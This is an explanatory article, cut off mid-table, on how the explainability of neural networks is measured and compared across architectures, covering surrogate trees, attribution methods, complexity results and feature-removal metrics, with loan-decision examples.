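# Measuring how explainable a neural network's decisions are, and comparing architectures by the measure

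## What does it mean to measure how explainable a network is?

In machine learning, explainability is the extent to which people can account for a trained model's decisions correctly and in terms they can use. Many authors call it interpretability. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system to people "in understandable terms", and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably. Doshi-Velez and Kim also found little agreement on how to evaluate interpretability, and researchers have since tried to replace loose judgements of it with numerical measures.

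A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. A bank might use one to decide on loans, with inputs such as the applicant's income, the sum requested and past defaults. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results on. The last layer estimates the chance that the applicant will default, and the bank refuses the loan if that estimate is above a cut-off. The network's output for each applicant is called a decision.

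An architecture is a network's design before training: the number and types of its layers and how they connect. The two best-known families are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and transformers, which let every part of the input influence every other part. Training starts with random weights, called the seed, then runs past cases through the network and measures the error. It repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022, *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*). The architecture and the weights from one training run together make a trained model, so two seeds give the bank two trained models of the same architecture.

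A bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans can print out every one of its weights, but they mean little to a reader. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about something a person can name. A network learns its own features and mixes them together, and the language model GPT-3 does this with 175 billion weights. A refused applicant may have a legal right to a reason. In the United States, as SMU (Singapore Management University) notes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain a denial of credit. *Which neural network makes more explainable decisions?* (Zhang, Sun and Wang, 2022) starts from an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused their loan and approved somebody else's. It proposes measuring how often, and how easily, such questions can be answered before anyone uses the network.

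### Kinds of explanation

Measures of explainability nearly always evaluate explanations. An explanation method takes a model and a decision and returns an explanation of that decision.

Explanation methods most often produce an attribution map, which gives each input feature a score for its part in the decision. For the loan, it might be a short list showing that the sum requested raised the estimated risk by 0.3 and income lowered it by 0.05. For a picture, it is a heat map over the pixels. Many methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly.

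A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a network's decisions, and it can imitate the whole network. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) describes a tree trained on a network's predictions. The tree generalised better than one trained directly on the data, but worse than the network itself. A bank that used such a tree to explain why it refused a loan would therefore be explaining a slightly different model from the one that made the decision.

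A surrogate can also cover only the neighbourhood of one decision. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many altered copies of the case by leaving parts of it out, runs them all through the model, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

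L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the model under study, π sets how close a copy must be to count, L is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near the case, and Ω is the complexity of *g*. The output is a weighted list of features, so a local surrogate ends up as an attribution map too. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier (a support vector machine, an older technique than neural networks) that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure gave no hint of this.

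Other explanations describe parts inside the network. A unit is a single neuron or channel, and researchers try to describe in words which inputs make it active. In the loan network, for example, one neuron might respond when the requested sum is large compared with income. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a good description should tell a person which inputs produce high activity and which do not. A circuit is a larger part of the network that suffices to perform one task. If a set of connections can still compare debt with income after a researcher disables everything else, it forms a circuit for that comparison.

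### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, documented a loan case in which a plausible explanation did not match the model's attributions. They built a credit scorer that combines four sets of decision trees with a neural network, calculated attributions for its decisions, and gave the strongest to a small language model to put into plain prose. One applicant, aged 34 and renting, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The scorer estimated a 94% chance of default. According to the generated text, the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income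 and home ownership status, and the venture made it higher. A loan officer might well find that plausible. But the largest attribution by far was for the size of the loan (+0.33), which the text left out. Age (−0.01), income (−0.06) and the venture (−0.07) had all lowered the estimate.

This is one audited case, and Pratama and Tseng are careful not to derive a failure rate from it. The attributions are also estimates. They came from averaging LIME with SHAP, a method that divides a decision among the features by a rule from game theory, and across the cases Pratama and Tseng examined, the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. The text certainly misreported the attributions, but whether it also misreported the model depends on how good the attributions were. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) is similarly cautious about a language model that makes the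 credit prediction itself and writes its own justification. The study treats the justification as unverified and compares it with SHAP attributions.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn against judging an explanation by how well people perform with it. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the model's mistakes and perform better, even though the highlighted words and punctuation were chosen at random. Jacovi and Goldberg also see no point in asking whether an explanation is faithful, yes or no. Because an explanation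 simplifies the model, the two will disagree on some input, so it is more useful to measure how faithful the explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### What a score depends on

Suppose somebody tells the bank that its network scores 0.7. For attribution maps, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write such a score as

*q* = Ψ(Φ, *x*, *f*, *ŷ*; τ)

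Here *f* is the trained model, *x* the input, *ŷ* the model's decision on that input, Φ the explanation method, and Ψ the metric, with settings τ. The model and the input determine the decision, so there are four things to choose: the trained model, the explanation method, the data and the metric.

Changing only the metric can reverse a result. Hedström and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs and applied three explanation methods to it. The plain gradient method came first on one metric of faithfulness and last on another. Descriptions of units have the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to pets, and six test images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. One metric is the share of the images activating the neuron that also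 fit its description, and on this the description "animal" gets a perfect 3 out of 3. Another is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either, and on this "animal" gets 3 out of 6.

Which of the four choices a researcher varies determines what the score evaluates. Varying the explanation method while keeping the model, data and metric fixed ranks methods, which is what Hedström and colleagues had in mind. Varying the model while keeping the method fixed ranks models, but a model may then score badly only because the explanation method suits it poorly.

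Ranking architectures takes more work, because an architecture makes no decisions until it has weights. It can only be graded through its trained models, and these can differ in both their decisions and the reasons for them. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. On German Credit, a small set of loan records, at least two of the 24 networks they compared disagreed about the outcome for 57% of test applicants. For the same applicant, two networks shared on average just over one of their five most important features, hardly more than a single network's attributions shared for two different applicants. German Credit is the extreme case. On a set of Taiwanese credit records, the disagreement fell to 8% of applicants and the overlap rose to nearly four features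 in five.

Suppose three seeds of architecture A score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.55, and three seeds of architecture B score 0.58, 0.51 and 0.53. The averages are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.54, but a researcher who trained each architecture once could have reported A ahead by as much as 0.11 or behind by as much as 0.10.

### Testing with people and without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations to do the real task. For example, loan officers or lawyers use them to look for discriminatory refusals, and the researcher counts how many they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the network's explanations with ones written by other people. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence of the three levels, but it is also the most expensive.

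Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the loan to be approved. They might also use the application and the explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. How well they predict it is called the model's simulatability.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, and involves no people. It appeals to anyone who wants to score dozens of trained models, since a computer can do all the work. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, and they list the choice of proxy among the field's open problems.

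A formula from Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, illustrates why. It rests on the old finding that people can handle about seven pieces of information at a time:

*E* = *w*₁/*N*ᵢ + *w*₂/*N*ₒ + *w*₃(1 − *I*)

*N*ᵢ is the number of pieces of information that go into the model, *N*ₒ is the number in the explanation, and *I*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly they interact. The weights *w* are a third each unless there is reason to change them. A loan model with eleven inputs, an explanation that names four of them and an interaction of 0.3 scores (1/11 + 1/4 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.35. Cutting the explanation to two features raises the score to 0.43. But the score doesn't depend on whether those features drove the decision, so a misleading explanation like the one Pratama and Tseng caught would score the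 same as a correct one of the same length.

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" names several different properties. Lipton's definition of simulatability is stricter than the one above, requiring that a person can work through every calculation in the model in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably settles on a single solution. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever a person can extract afterwards, such as a text, a heat map or similar past cases, and it need not reveal how the model works.

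A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Mathematicians fully understand how a linear model with thousands of inputs trains, but no loan officer could work through it by hand. Lipton suggests that a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton therefore asks that anyone making a claim about interpretability define the term first. This applies to ranking architectures by how interpretable they are.

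Researchers have proposed four broad kinds of score. Some researchers train a decision tree to imitate the network and measure how deep the tree has to be. Some remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and record how far the model's output falls. Others check whether the explanation itself points to the right part of the input, stays stable under small changes, and is short but still informative. Others test how well people or language models can describe what the network's units respond to.

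## How simple a model is needed to imitate the network's decisions?

Sun Jun, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, wants to help organisations that need explainable decisions choose between neural networks. To guide that choice, his team, Zhang and colleagues, measures how often and how easily people can explain a network's decisions. According to the university, the researchers break the network's choices down into a decision tree and measure its height, the largest number of yes-or-no questions between the top of the tree and an answer. The tree for a network that decides whether to take an umbrella might need two questions, about clouds and yesterday's rain. The tree for a network that decides on loans needs more, starting with questions about income, credit rating and existing debts.

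Tree height is a suitable measure for explaining a decision to a refused loan applicant, because the path through the tree is the explanation and the height limits its length. For example, the bank can tell the applicant that their income was under $30,000, they requested over $20,000, and they had at least one past default.

Zhang and colleagues wrote algorithms that compute both measurements for any network a user supplies, and ran them on several networks trained on benchmark datasets. The networks' decisions often had low explainability. The researchers connect this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no relevant change, but the network's decision flips. A short rule in terms that people use can hardly account for such a flip. Networks that had undergone robust training, which trains them to withstand these alterations, were not necessarily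 easier to explain. Retraining the networks on samples that the algorithms had generated did make their decisions easier to explain. That result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the samples came from the same algorithms that compute the score.

A short explanation can still be unacceptable. Zhang (2022), in *Towards Explainable Neural Network Fairness*, points out that a network has a fairness problem if the only possible explanation of a decision rests on race or gender. A network that refused every applicant of one race would be among the most explainable if judged by height alone.

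### A worked comparison

Two hypothetical loan networks have the same accuracy. A decision tree of height 3, which has at most 2³ = 8 leaves (end points), matches network A on 95% of decisions. Matching network B as often requires a tree of height 9, with up to 2⁹ = 512 leaves. An applicant refused by A gets a reason with at most three conditions, while one refused by B may get a reason with nine.

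INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, applies the limit of about seven pieces of information to models by counting their rules or nodes. A full tree of height 3 contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 questions, so a loan officer might just be able to take in all of A's tree. B's tree could contain 511 questions, and even a single path through it can have more than seven. The limit is only a rough guide, since a loan officer who has the tree on paper needn't hold it in memory.

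The ranking depends on how much agreement the bank demands. Suppose further fitting gives these heights:

| Agreement demanded | Tree height for A | Tree height for B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 95% | 3 | 9 |
| 99% | 14 | 10 |

Network A follows a simple rule for nearly all applicants and behaves irregularly for a few, while B applies one elaborate rule consistently. A looks far more explainable if the required agreement is 95%, but B does if it is 99%. The bank could also fix the height at seven and compare agreement, which comes closer to measuring how often a decision has an explanation of tolerable length. B then scores 90% and A at least 95%.

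High overall agreement can hide disagreement on the decisions that need explaining. If the network refuses 80 of 1,000 applicants, a tree of height 0, which approves everybody, agrees with it 92% of the time. A tree with 95% agreement might match all 920 approvals but only 30 of the 80 refusals, leaving 50 refused applicants whom the tree would approve. A bank that must give reasons to refused applicants should measure agreement on refusals separately.

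### Which cases the tree has to match

The height of the tree needed to imitate a network depends on which inputs the researcher samples. For example, network B refuses an applicant who has an income of $40,000 and requests $20,000. If the researcher varies both amounts by at most $500, B may refuse every altered copy, and a tree of height 0 matches it perfectly. If the researcher varies them by up to $5,000, B may approve some copies, and the tree then needs a question or two. A tree that imitates B across all applicants needs nine questions.

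Small neighbourhoods therefore make the network look easier to explain, and they also make the explanation less dependable. AIhub's *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) describes a mathematical bound under which explanations that accurately fit all the training data within large neighbourhoods are likely to fit unseen data better. A second bound roughly links how easily simple models can approximate a network around each case to how well the network performs on new data. Researchers who report a height should also report the neighbourhood size, and compare networks only at the same size.

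The sampling method matters as well as the radius. Altering features independently, as LIME often does, can produce a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. The network still produces a decision for that applicant, and a tree that has to reproduce it may need extra splits that no real customer will ever reach.

The height also depends on the procedure that builds the tree. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) warns that growing a tree from data can produce a larger one than necessary. Most procedures choose one question at a time, picking the one that best separates approvals from refusals. Suppose a network refuses applicants who have either a past default or an existing loan, but not those with both or neither. If the four combinations are equally common, neither question alone separates approvals from refusals, so the procedure may start with an irrelevant question and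 build a taller tree than the two questions require. A fitted tree therefore shows that a tree of its height is enough, but a shorter one might be too.

A long path can also give a short explanation. A path of nine questions might test income five times, the sum requested three times and past defaults once. The explanation then needs only three conditions: income between $30,000 and $35,000, a sum between $18,000 and $22,000, and a past default. Acharya (2024) summarises a paper by Souza, Cicalese, Laber and Molinaro that measures a tree by the number of different features on the path to a decision. By that count, B's tree of height 9 could give shorter explanations than a tree of height 5 that tests five different features.

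### Do people find longer calculations harder?

All of this assumes that people cope worse as the number of steps grows. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption with 1,000 people. It estimates the work a person would have to do by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input.

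Each question in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and making the comparison. Reaching the leaf takes two more. In one example tree, one input requires five questions and 17 operations, while another requires ten questions and 32 operations. The count therefore depends on both the model and the input. By the same arithmetic, the longest path in network A's tree takes 11 operations and the longest in B's takes 29.

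The participants worked with decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into a probability) and small neural networks with a hidden layer of three neurons. The data were artificial, with two to five input features, and simple enough for every model to reach 100% accuracy. Each participant first calculated a model's output for one input, with worksheets that led them through the sums for the regressions and networks. They then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output, without new blanks to fill in for the sums. Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

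| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50% on each task. On the changed input, people did no better than chance with the neural network. On the original input they beat chance, and there was no evidence that the logistic regression was easier than the network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so alike.

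People took longer on models with more operations, and some needed over half an hour to work through a network. Accuracy fell clearly as operations increased for decision trees, but regressions and networks showed no clear trend. Their operation counts also hardly overlapped, so it is hard to tell whether people struggled because of the number of steps or the kind of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to follow models beyond about 100 operations, but leave open whether the number itself is the cause. The study supports using operation counts to compare one tree with another, but gives much weaker support for using them to compare trees with networks.

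The operation count has a more basic limitation as a way of ranking neural networks. Every input to a network of this kind passes through the same multiplications and additions, so the count depends on the architecture and not on the weights. Two networks trained from different seeds get the same score even if one follows a simple rule and the other an erratic one. The count therefore avoids the seed-to-seed variation that complicates other scores. But any network of practical size uses far more than 100 operations, so the count only ranks such networks by size.

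### A tree that matches the network exactly

Researchers can avoid choosing an agreement level by converting the network into a decision tree that always gives the same answer as the network. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so each neuron is either on or off. The tree's questions determine which neurons are on, and once that is known, the rest of the network is a weighted sum.

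This loan-approval network is small enough to convert by hand. Its inputs are income *x* and existing debt *y*, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Its two hidden neurons compute *h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *y* − 2), and it approves the loan if *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1 is at least zero.

1. Is *x* greater than *y*? If not, *h*₁ is zero, the total cannot exceed −1, and the answer is "refuse".
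2. If so, is *y* greater than 2? If it is, both neurons are on, and the network approves when *x* − 2*y* + 1 ≥ 0.
3. If *y* is 2 or less, only the first neuron is on, and the network approves when *x* − *y* − 1 ≥ 0.

An applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $25,000 has *x* = 5 and *y* = 2.5. Both neurons are on, and 5 − 5 + 1 = 1, so the network approves. The tree has height 3 and agrees with the network on every possible applicant.

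*Towards Interpretable ANNs* introduced an exact, layer-by-layer conversion of this kind for ReLU networks. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to convolutional networks, recurrent networks (which process sequences step by step) and more activation functions, and built a faster algorithm called RENTT. In their experiments, RENTT saved computing time and memory, though they say that scaling problems may still arise with images.

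The resulting tree may still be too complex to understand, as Monke and colleagues acknowledge. A single question in it can involve several inputs, as "is *x* greater than *y*?" does, and in a network with twenty inputs it can depend on a weighted sum of all twenty. They therefore summarise the tree as importance scores for the features, which brings the explanation back to an attribution map. These scores come directly from the network's weights, so they can be used to check other methods. LIME and SHAP gave different explanations from RENTT, the gap widened in more complex cases, and only RENTT matched expectations where the correct explanation was known. Monke and colleagues also note that "importance" has more than one meaning, so part of the gap may reflect different definitions.

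An exact tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If each of *n* neurons is either on or off, they have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten neurons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Many combinations never occur, but the number that do can still be enormous. Neurons that don't affect any decision can also make the tree larger, so its height partly measures how the network is built rather than how complicated its decisions are.

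Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, define interpretation without any limit on size. A model *E* interprets a network *f* if *E* is an explainable model and

|*f*(*x*) − *E*(*x*)| < δ for every input *x*

where δ is the permitted error. This is stricter than 95% agreement on a sample, because a single bad miss anywhere disqualifies *E*. But their test for an explainable model is that people can know the overall effect of each of its parameters on the output, and they count piecewise linear models as passing it. A ReLU network is itself piecewise linear, so by this route it can serve as an explanation of other networks.

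Dong and colleagues replaced the curved activation functions of a clothing-image classifier with a few straight segments. The original network, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons, was 88.44% accurate. The imitation was 88.13% accurate with three segments per neuron and 88.51% with five. But three segments in each of 320 neurons allow up to 3³²⁰ combinations, a number with 153 digits, so Dong and colleagues work out the linear formula only for the inputs somebody supplies. That can be useful for a decision about one loan applicant, but a loan officer cannot read the whole model. Without some limit on the imitation's size, a perfect match is little evidence that people can understand a network, which is the reason to measure height.

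### Short trees over pixels

How much a short tree explains depends on its questions. Questions about income and past defaults mean something to an applicant, but an image network's inputs are thousands of pixels, which mean little individually. To tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, a tree might need to check little more than whether the centre of the image is dark, since a 1 usually has ink there and a 0 does not. Such a tree could agree with the network on most images and earn it an excellent score, but it would tell a person only about one spot in the image, not whether the network responds to the roundness of the 0.

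On harder images, trees imitate the network badly. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) report in *Making decision trees accurate again* that the accuracy of decision trees on images is up to 40% below that of neural networks. If a network classifies 90 images in 100 correctly and a tree only 50, they must disagree on at least 40. The tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* applies a learned filter at each branch instead of testing one pixel, so a person who follows a path has to interpret a series of filters.

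The decision tree can instead test the activity of the network's own neurons. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) fitted a separate tree to each layer of networks with ten hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Averaged over three seeds, the trees needed fewer tests in the deeper layers. According to the paper, a tree gives a clear interpretation only if it is concise enough. Even a concise tree consists of tests such as "is neuron 31 active?", which help a person only if someone knows what neuron 31 responds to.

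Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, used parts of objects instead of neurons. Their tree shows which parts activate which filters in a convolutional network, and how much each part contributes to a prediction. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) first extracts visual concepts from a convolutional network and then fits a tree to them. The tree explained the network at least as well as a linear model did, and better when there were few concepts. The researchers tried several maximum depths and chose a shallow tree that they found meaningful and usable.

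Questions about object parts or concepts are far easier to read, but they complicate the measurement. If researchers choose a depth for readability, they cannot also use it as the network's score, so they would have to fix the depth and compare agreement. The score would then depend on both the network's decisions and how well the extraction method finds concepts in each architecture.

### How hard is it to compute an exact explanation?

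Another approach measures how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions exactly, without imitating the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) consider models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and three questions a person might have about a decision. What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it? What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it, whatever the others are? If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

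For example, a small linear model could decide loan applications by adding up points. Each applicant starts with 1 point. A steady job adds 3 and owning a home adds 1, while a past default subtracts 4, a large request subtracts 2 and having another loan subtracts 1. The bank approves anyone with zero or more points. An applicant with a steady job, no home, a past default, a large request and no other loan has 1 + 3 − 4 − 2 = −2 points, so the bank refuses.

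- One change is enough to reverse the decision. With a smaller request the applicant would have exactly zero points.
- The past default and the large request together settle the refusal. Even an applicant with a job, a home and no other loan would end on −1. No single fact settles it.
- Among the 16 possible applicants with a past default, the model approves 3.

With five inputs, a computer can check all 32 possible applicants, but with 60 inputs there are more than 10¹⁸. For a linear model, a computer can answer the first two questions without checking every applicant, by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and working down the list. In a network, changing two inputs together can have an effect that neither change has alone, so the ranking is not enough.

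Barceló and colleagues therefore ask how the work grows with the size of the model. For some questions the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, which they treat as manageable. Others are NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that fast for every case and most computer scientists believe there is none. Two further classes appear in their results. Problems that are complete for Σ₂ᵖ are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems are the hard problems of counting. One family of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into a strictly easier class. They obtained these results:

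| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse the decision? | manageable | manageable | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer inputs settle it? | NP-complete | manageable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it? | manageable | manageable | coNP-complete (the mirror image of NP-complete) |
| How many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | manageable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

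The questions are never easier to answer for multilayer networks than for trees or linear models, which fits the common belief that multilayer networks are less interpretable. The counting question is equally hard for networks and linear models, though a computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. One question is easier for trees than for linear models, and another is easier for linear models than for trees.

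The second row also matters for tree height. A path through a tree always determines the decision, but it may include unnecessary conditions, and finding the smallest set that suffices is NP-complete even for a decision tree. So when a bank uses a path in a short tree to explain a decision, the explanation may be longer than necessary, and there may be no quick way to make it as short as possible.

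These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues turned to parameterised complexity, which treats the number of changes *k* separately from the size of the model. Some NP-complete problems become manageable when *k* is small, while others stay hard. For example, finding *k* junctions on a road map that between them touch every road takes time proportional to about 2ᵏ times the size of the map. They proved that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 3*t* + 3 layers than for networks with 9*t* + 27, for any whole number *t* from 1 upwards, so it is easier for 6 layers than for 36. The proof assumes that a certain series of complexity classes gets harder at each step, and it covers networks whose weights have a limited number of digits. It does not show whether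 6 layers are easier than 12.

Comparing architectures by complexity has the advantage of needing no training runs, and so no seeds. But complexity describes the worst case in a whole family of networks, so a bank can't use it to choose between two trained ones. A network with 36 layers may be easy to explain and one with 6 layers hard. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation, along with the dependence on which questions a researcher picks. They test only whether their definition agrees with common beliefs about interpretability, and don't present it as the right one.

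Later research has moved towards the conditions that banks face. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when a computer can efficiently explain combinations of models, such as the credit scorer that Pratama and Tseng built from trees and a neural network. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines explanations that consider only inputs resembling the data. The counting question above instead gives equal weight to every combination of answers, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

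## What happens when the inputs an explanation marks are removed?

Researchers can check a surrogate tree by comparing its decisions with the network's. An attribution map makes no decisions, so they usually check it by removing the inputs it scores highest and measuring how far the network's output falls. In the loan case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the size of the loan had the highest attribution by a wide margin. To test this, someone could replace the applicant's $92,000 with an average loan amount, run the scorer again, and see whether the estimated 94% chance of default dropped. If it hardly moved, the attributions would be suspect.

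### Removing features in order

A full removal test works through the whole ranking:

1. Run the model on the intact input and record its output for the class it chose, such as a probability of 0.9 for "refuse".
2. Rank the features by their attributions.
3. Remove the top feature, run the model again and record how far the output has fallen. Few networks can take an input with a hole in it, so "removing" usually means overwriting. A word becomes a blank placeholder, and a pixel becomes grey or random noise.
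4. Remove the second feature as well, then the third, and so on.
5. Average the falls.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a model *f*, an input *x* with *N* features and a removal order *r*, it is

AOPC(*f*, *x*, *r*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ)], summed over *i* = 1 to *N*

The measure is the average gap between the starting output and the curve on a graph of output against the number of features removed. A good ranking makes the output drop sharply early, so the gap is large at every later step and the average is high.

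Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the measure for heat maps over images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the squares that the heat map ranked highest, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared mainly about the top of the ranking. They compared three explanation methods with a random order on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Heat maps made from plain gradients did worse than the random order on one collection, whose images differed from those used to train the network.

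Samek and colleagues warn that the score depends on the network as well as the explanation method, since a network that classifies at random gives random heat maps. They also computed AOPC at successive points in one network's training, and it rose with accuracy. They suggest that AOPC could help assess how well a network performs, at least among networks with the same layout. This link complicates comparisons between architectures, because a higher AOPC may only mean that one network is better trained.

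### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the standard versions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. If *m*(*x*) is the model's probability for its chosen answer and *r* is the set of words that an explanation marks, then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

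sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a network gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation marks the words "a joy from start to finish". The probability drops to 0.30 without those words, and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the marked words mattered, and low sufficiency, meaning they were nearly enough on their own. Some researchers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both.

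Many methods score every word instead of marking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, gradients 0.142 and attention weights (the weights a network gives to words when it combines them) 0.129, while random scores got 0.058. Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked, and LIME agreed much less, so attention was the more plausible explanation but the less faithful one by this test.

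*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points to a contradiction in using human explanations as the standard for machine ones, since the words people choose don't necessarily score highly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness either. The paper also observes that both measures depend on the properties of the model, and it tests several kinds, from logistic regression to the transformer RoBERTa.

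Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) define the two measures slightly differently in *Normalized AOPC*, and the rest of the arithmetic here follows their definitions. They remove every feature, one at a time. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-ranked features go first, and sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-ranked go first. A low sufficiency score still means that the top-ranked features are nearly enough on their own, because they stay in place longest.

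### Deletion and insertion

Image researchers often summarize the same kind of curve with two scores, called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the most important, and averages the network's output over the steps, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank or heavily blurred image, restores the pixels in the same order, and averages the output in the same way, so higher is better.

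Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a picture showing a dog, and this output falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as successive quarters of the pixels are removed. Deletion is the average of those four outputs, 0.2. AOPC is the average drop from the starting output, which is 0.7 because the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Deletion and AOPC add up to the starting output, so if that is known, either score can be calculated from the other. If the output rises to 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9 as the pixels are restored, insertion is the average of these outputs, about 0.71. These scores tend to rise with the network's confidence, which complicates comparisons between architectures.

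### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Edin and colleagues show with two very small models why researchers cannot simply compare AOPC from one model to another. Each model takes four yes-or-no features and adds up weights:

*f*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄

*f*₂ = 0.0*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. In models like these, the weights are the correct attributions, so each explanation is perfectly faithful. The output falls as follows when features are removed:

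| Features removed | *f*₁, highest first | *f*₂, highest first | *f*₁, lowest first | *f*₂, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

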